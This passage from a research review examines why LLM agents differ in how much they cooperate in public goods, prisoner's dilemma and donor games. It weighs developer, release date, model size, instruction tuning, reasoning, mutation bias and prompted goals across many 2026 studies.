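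Models also respond differently to the size of the penalties. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the game unchanged for a player who cares only about the penalties, but cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models and by amounts that depended on the language of the prompt.

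The main experiments also differ from one another in much more than the models:

| Experiment | Models | Goal or role in the prompt | Sanction | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Maximise own units | Refusal, fines in one version | 5 per model | Giving rose with Claude, had no trend with Gemini, fell with GPT-4o |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Assigned strategy | Fines, also for not punishing | 1 per setting | Punishers spread when costs were stated |
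| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 4 conventional, 3 reasoning | None | Fines and rewards | 5, or 1 for costly models | Conventional models contributed more |
| Li and Shirado, public goods | 5 conventional, 5 reasoning | None | None | 100 trials per model | Reasoning versions contributed less |
| Gupta and colleagues | 7 | Altruistic or selfish strategy | Fines | 10 per starting mix | DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest in the rich environment |
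| Willis and colleagues, February version | 6 | Collective or exploitative | None | 100 per game and group size | Exploitative agents won 500 of 600 runs |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | 7 | Maximise own total | Gossip and refusal | 5 per setting | Gossip raised giving in every model |
| Ng and Shen | DeepSeek-V3 | Own utility only | Fines, among others | 1 per version | Earnings were lowest with fines |
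| Bin Tareaf | 11 | Neutral persona | Fines | 30 per model at baseline | Fines lowered contributions in 4 of 9 models |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | None | Fines | 24 groups per setting | Contributions were lower with fines at every size |
| Huynh and colleagues | 5 | None, or own payoff | None | 10 games per condition | A selfish goal cut pointless contributions in three models |
| Affonso | 25 | None in the sample prompt | Retaliation only | 1 or 5 per pairing | Cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent |

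Almost any two rows differ in several columns, so only comparisons within a single study can identify the cause of a difference between models.

### The developer's name

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation but supports this with averages and ranges, not a formal test. In a rough check using the published rates, the developer accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in cooperation among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developer names assigned at random would account for about 10 per cent on average, so knowing a model's developer does give some information about how much it cooperates.

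Much of that information concerns four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, more than any of the five OpenAI and Google models that faced the same fixed strategies, but they are too closely related to count as independent cases. Among the 16 cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

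Models from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers. Bin Tareaf tested seven Qwen models, all from Alibaba. In the final round of the public goods game, they contributed 0, 48, 50, 79, 89, 100 and 100 per cent of the endowment.

Models from different developers also differ in many ways at once, including their training text, size, human feedback and rules for good answers. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, makes Claude models behave more consistently, but acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause. Testing the idea would require two versions of Claude that differ only in this step, which only Anthropic could make.

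### Release date

Newer models are sometimes less cooperative than older ones and sometimes more. Affonso emphasises the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but these models come from product lines of different sizes. Within the Mini line, cooperation still fell steeply, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent. Among OpenAI's larger models, it fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models became much more cooperative over the generations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, at 35.7 against 56.2 per cent.

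*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four recent models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The game and the method of writing strategies also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model generation.

Release date is a rough stand-in for changes in training that developers mostly do not publish. The mixed differences between older and newer models suggest that these changes have not consistently made models more or less cooperative.

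### Model size

In Affonso's results, the larger Claude models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that size matters, but part of the gap comes from how often their partners cooperated. Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku's. The models also responded differently to cooperation. After a partner cooperated, Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time and Haiku 69 per cent, while after a defection both cooperated about 5 per cent of the time.

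These response rates imply that if Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first, instead of 37 per cent. Opus cooperated in 68 per cent, so nearly half of the gap between the models reflects how their partners behaved. Opus may itself have caused some of that difference in partners' behaviour, since a strategy like tit-for-tat responds to cooperation with cooperation.

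The cleanest evidence on size comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo tested the six sizes of Qwen 2.5 with and without instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows requests. Teo also used five sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), two levels of numerical compression and three wordings of the prompt. Each of the 360 combinations played the ten-round public goods game without fines.

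Because every level of each setting occurs equally often with every level of the others, a regression can separate their average effects. Teo reports these per standard deviation of each setting. Converted to the full range that Teo tested, with 20 tokens to contribute, they come to roughly:

| Change | Effect on first contribution | Effect on average contribution, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-tuned model | +4.8 tokens | +3.2 tokens |
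| 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | −0.6, not significant | −1.9 |
| Temperature of 0.2 to 1.3 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Four-bit to eight-bit precision | −0.2, not significant | −0.2, not significant |

A 64-fold increase in model size did not reliably change how much agents gave at first, but it lowered what they gave later by about a tenth of the endowment. Size had a clearer effect on how agents reacted to others. In a separate test, Teo told agents what the other players would contribute on average and varied that amount. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5B model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, the 7B model 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32B model 0.47 to 0.70, depending on temperature. People who cooperate conditionally typically give 0.5 to 0.7 more for each extra token.

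These effects may not carry over to another prompt. Bin Tareaf ran two of the Qwen 2.5 models that Teo used, with the same number of players, endowment, return and rounds. The 14B model ended well above the 7B model in Bin Tareaf's study (79 against 48 per cent of the endowment) but below it in Teo's (62 against 78 per cent). The studies differed in prompt wording and some technical settings, and together these differences evidently mattered at least as much as doubling the model's size.

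A small model may contribute a lot because it tends to name large numbers, not because it is cooperating. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compares 41 models across six games. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B, contributed 8.7 to 9.8 units a round to avert a shared disaster, although a fair share was 1.25. They also took 9.5 to 10 units from a common resource, where cooperating meant taking less.

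### Instruction tuning

Tuning had the largest effect on first contributions in Teo's factorial experiment. Tuned models contributed more than base models, by almost a quarter of the endowment. Teo attributes this to tuning giving models a cooperative starting point. Li and Shirado similarly suspect that human feedback rewards prosocial answers.

The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Teo asked the tuned models to decide how many tokens to put in the pot. The base models received the same rules followed by an unfinished sentence, "Round 1: participant P1 places", and supplied the next words. A base model's answer therefore predicts how a text continues, and texts about such games may contain many low or moderate numbers. Teo could have given the tuned models the unfinished sentence too. If they still contributed almost 5 tokens more than the base models, the difference would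 have to come from the tuning.

Even a clean result would not show which part of the tuning matters, because tuning usually combines example answers with feedback on many unrelated tasks. Researchers can investigate this with open models by training copies of one base model on different material and then running the same game with each. Zarov and colleagues came close to this experiment with their team-trained model, but they did not compare it with the starting model. Adding a second copy, trained for the same length of time on tasks without teammates, would show whether agents responded differently to fines because they had learned to cooperate or because they had more training.

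### Reasoning

Reasoning at the moment of choice can undermine cooperation in some models. Li and Shirado compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, Qwen3-30B stopped contributing altogether, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. They also found that GPT-4o contributed far less when prompted to reason in steps. In Bin Tareaf's study, Qwen3-8B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped by 99 percentage points when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

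Reasoning does not always change how much a model cooperates. In Affonso's games, switching on thinking changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by at most 2 percentage points. That comparison may understate the effect of reasoning, because with thinking off the models still wrote some visible text with each choice, which could have served as a shorter form of reasoning.

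Switching a model's reasoning on and off can't isolate the effect of training it to reason, because the model has had the same training in both modes. Comparisons between separate models disagree about that effect. In Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contributed less than DeepSeek-V3 (0 against 23 per cent). In Affonso's repeated games, R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (37 against 31 per cent). Repetition could explain the reversal, since a partner can retaliate only in a repeated game. If so, reasoning will lower cooperation in some games and raise it in others.

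### Opening generosity and mutation bias

Initial generosity does not seem to be the main difference between models, since models with similar opening contributions can end far apart. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of the eleven models opened by giving 40 to 57 per cent of the endowment, but by the last round those eight were giving between 48 and 99 per cent. Qwen3-14B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B all started at 50 per cent and ended at 50, 89 and 99 per cent respectively.

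Affonso's results support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 90 per cent of first rounds, Gemini 3 Pro in 87 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in all of them. In the tenth and last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate, the rates were 1.5, 0 and 57 per cent. First moves matter most in single-round games, but in longer games, how agents react to one another and to the approaching end explains more of the difference between models.

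These games involve no inheritance, so they cannot rule out that a generous first generation helped the Claude populations in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. A direct test would be to start populations of all three models with the same strategies. If the gap between Claude and GPT-4o disappeared, the difference in first generations would explain it.

The gap could reappear because the models rewrite strategies differently. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition shows how to measure such a mutation bias, but they used only one model and arithmetic problems. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) extends the evidence to seven models, which repeatedly rewrote short programs with no selection among the results. Across 50 prompt variants, with 30 repetitions, the programs converged on a limited range of structures. This makes some drift likely in any model that rewrites strategies. It doesn't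 show that Claude drifts towards generosity and GPT-4o away from it, as they would have to for mutation bias to explain their results.

In the donor game, the same model writes the strategies and plays them, so a difference between models could come from either job. An experiment could separate the two by having Claude rewrite strategies for GPT-4o agents to play, and GPT-4o rewrite them for Claude agents. If donations rose whenever Claude was the writer, even when survivors were chosen at random, the best explanation would be mutation bias, a bias in how Claude rewrites strategies. If they rose whenever Claude was the player, the cause would be how Claude applies a strategy.

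### The goal in the prompt

The goal is the easiest of these factors to isolate, because an experimenter can add one sentence without changing anything else. Huynh and colleagues did this in their disaster game and found a large effect. When they checked for other causes, they found that removing moral language such as "must" and "disaster" made little difference to most models' contributions, and that deleting the hints at an equal split did not lower any model's contributions.

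The goal did not affect all models in the same way. These are average contributions out of 40 units, with neutral wording and a statement that only the player's own payoff matters:

| Model | 0% risk of losing savings if the group misses its target | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
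| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, each player can expect to keep 36 units if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everybody contributes the fair share. Only Luna contributed little at 10 per cent risk and the fair share at 90 per cent. Claude and Gemini contributed the fair share whenever there was any risk, which could reflect extreme caution or a habit of splitting the target equally.

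Misunderstanding the payoffs probably doesn't explain the differences. With the original prompt, which stated no goal, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which of two plans paid more, but they then contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk.

Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and no version that asked players to care about the group, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from having an explicit goal at all and how much from the goal being selfish. A stated role can have just as strong an effect. Bin Tareaf found that Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when given a self-interested persona, though both had always cooperated without it.

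Such instructions do not always have the intended effect. Teo's competitive wording, which asked agents to maximise their own earnings, made no difference on average because larger models contributed less under it and smaller ones more. In Han and colleagues' experiment, when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if called cooperative. The game's setting may contribute to these mixed results, since in a criminal interrogation a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police.

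Every model in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game receives the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain why the models behave differently, but they may differ in whether they interpret giving as a way to achieve it. If the gap between Claude and GPT-4o stayed the same whether the prompt gave no goal, a selfish goal or a group goal, it would more likely come from training.
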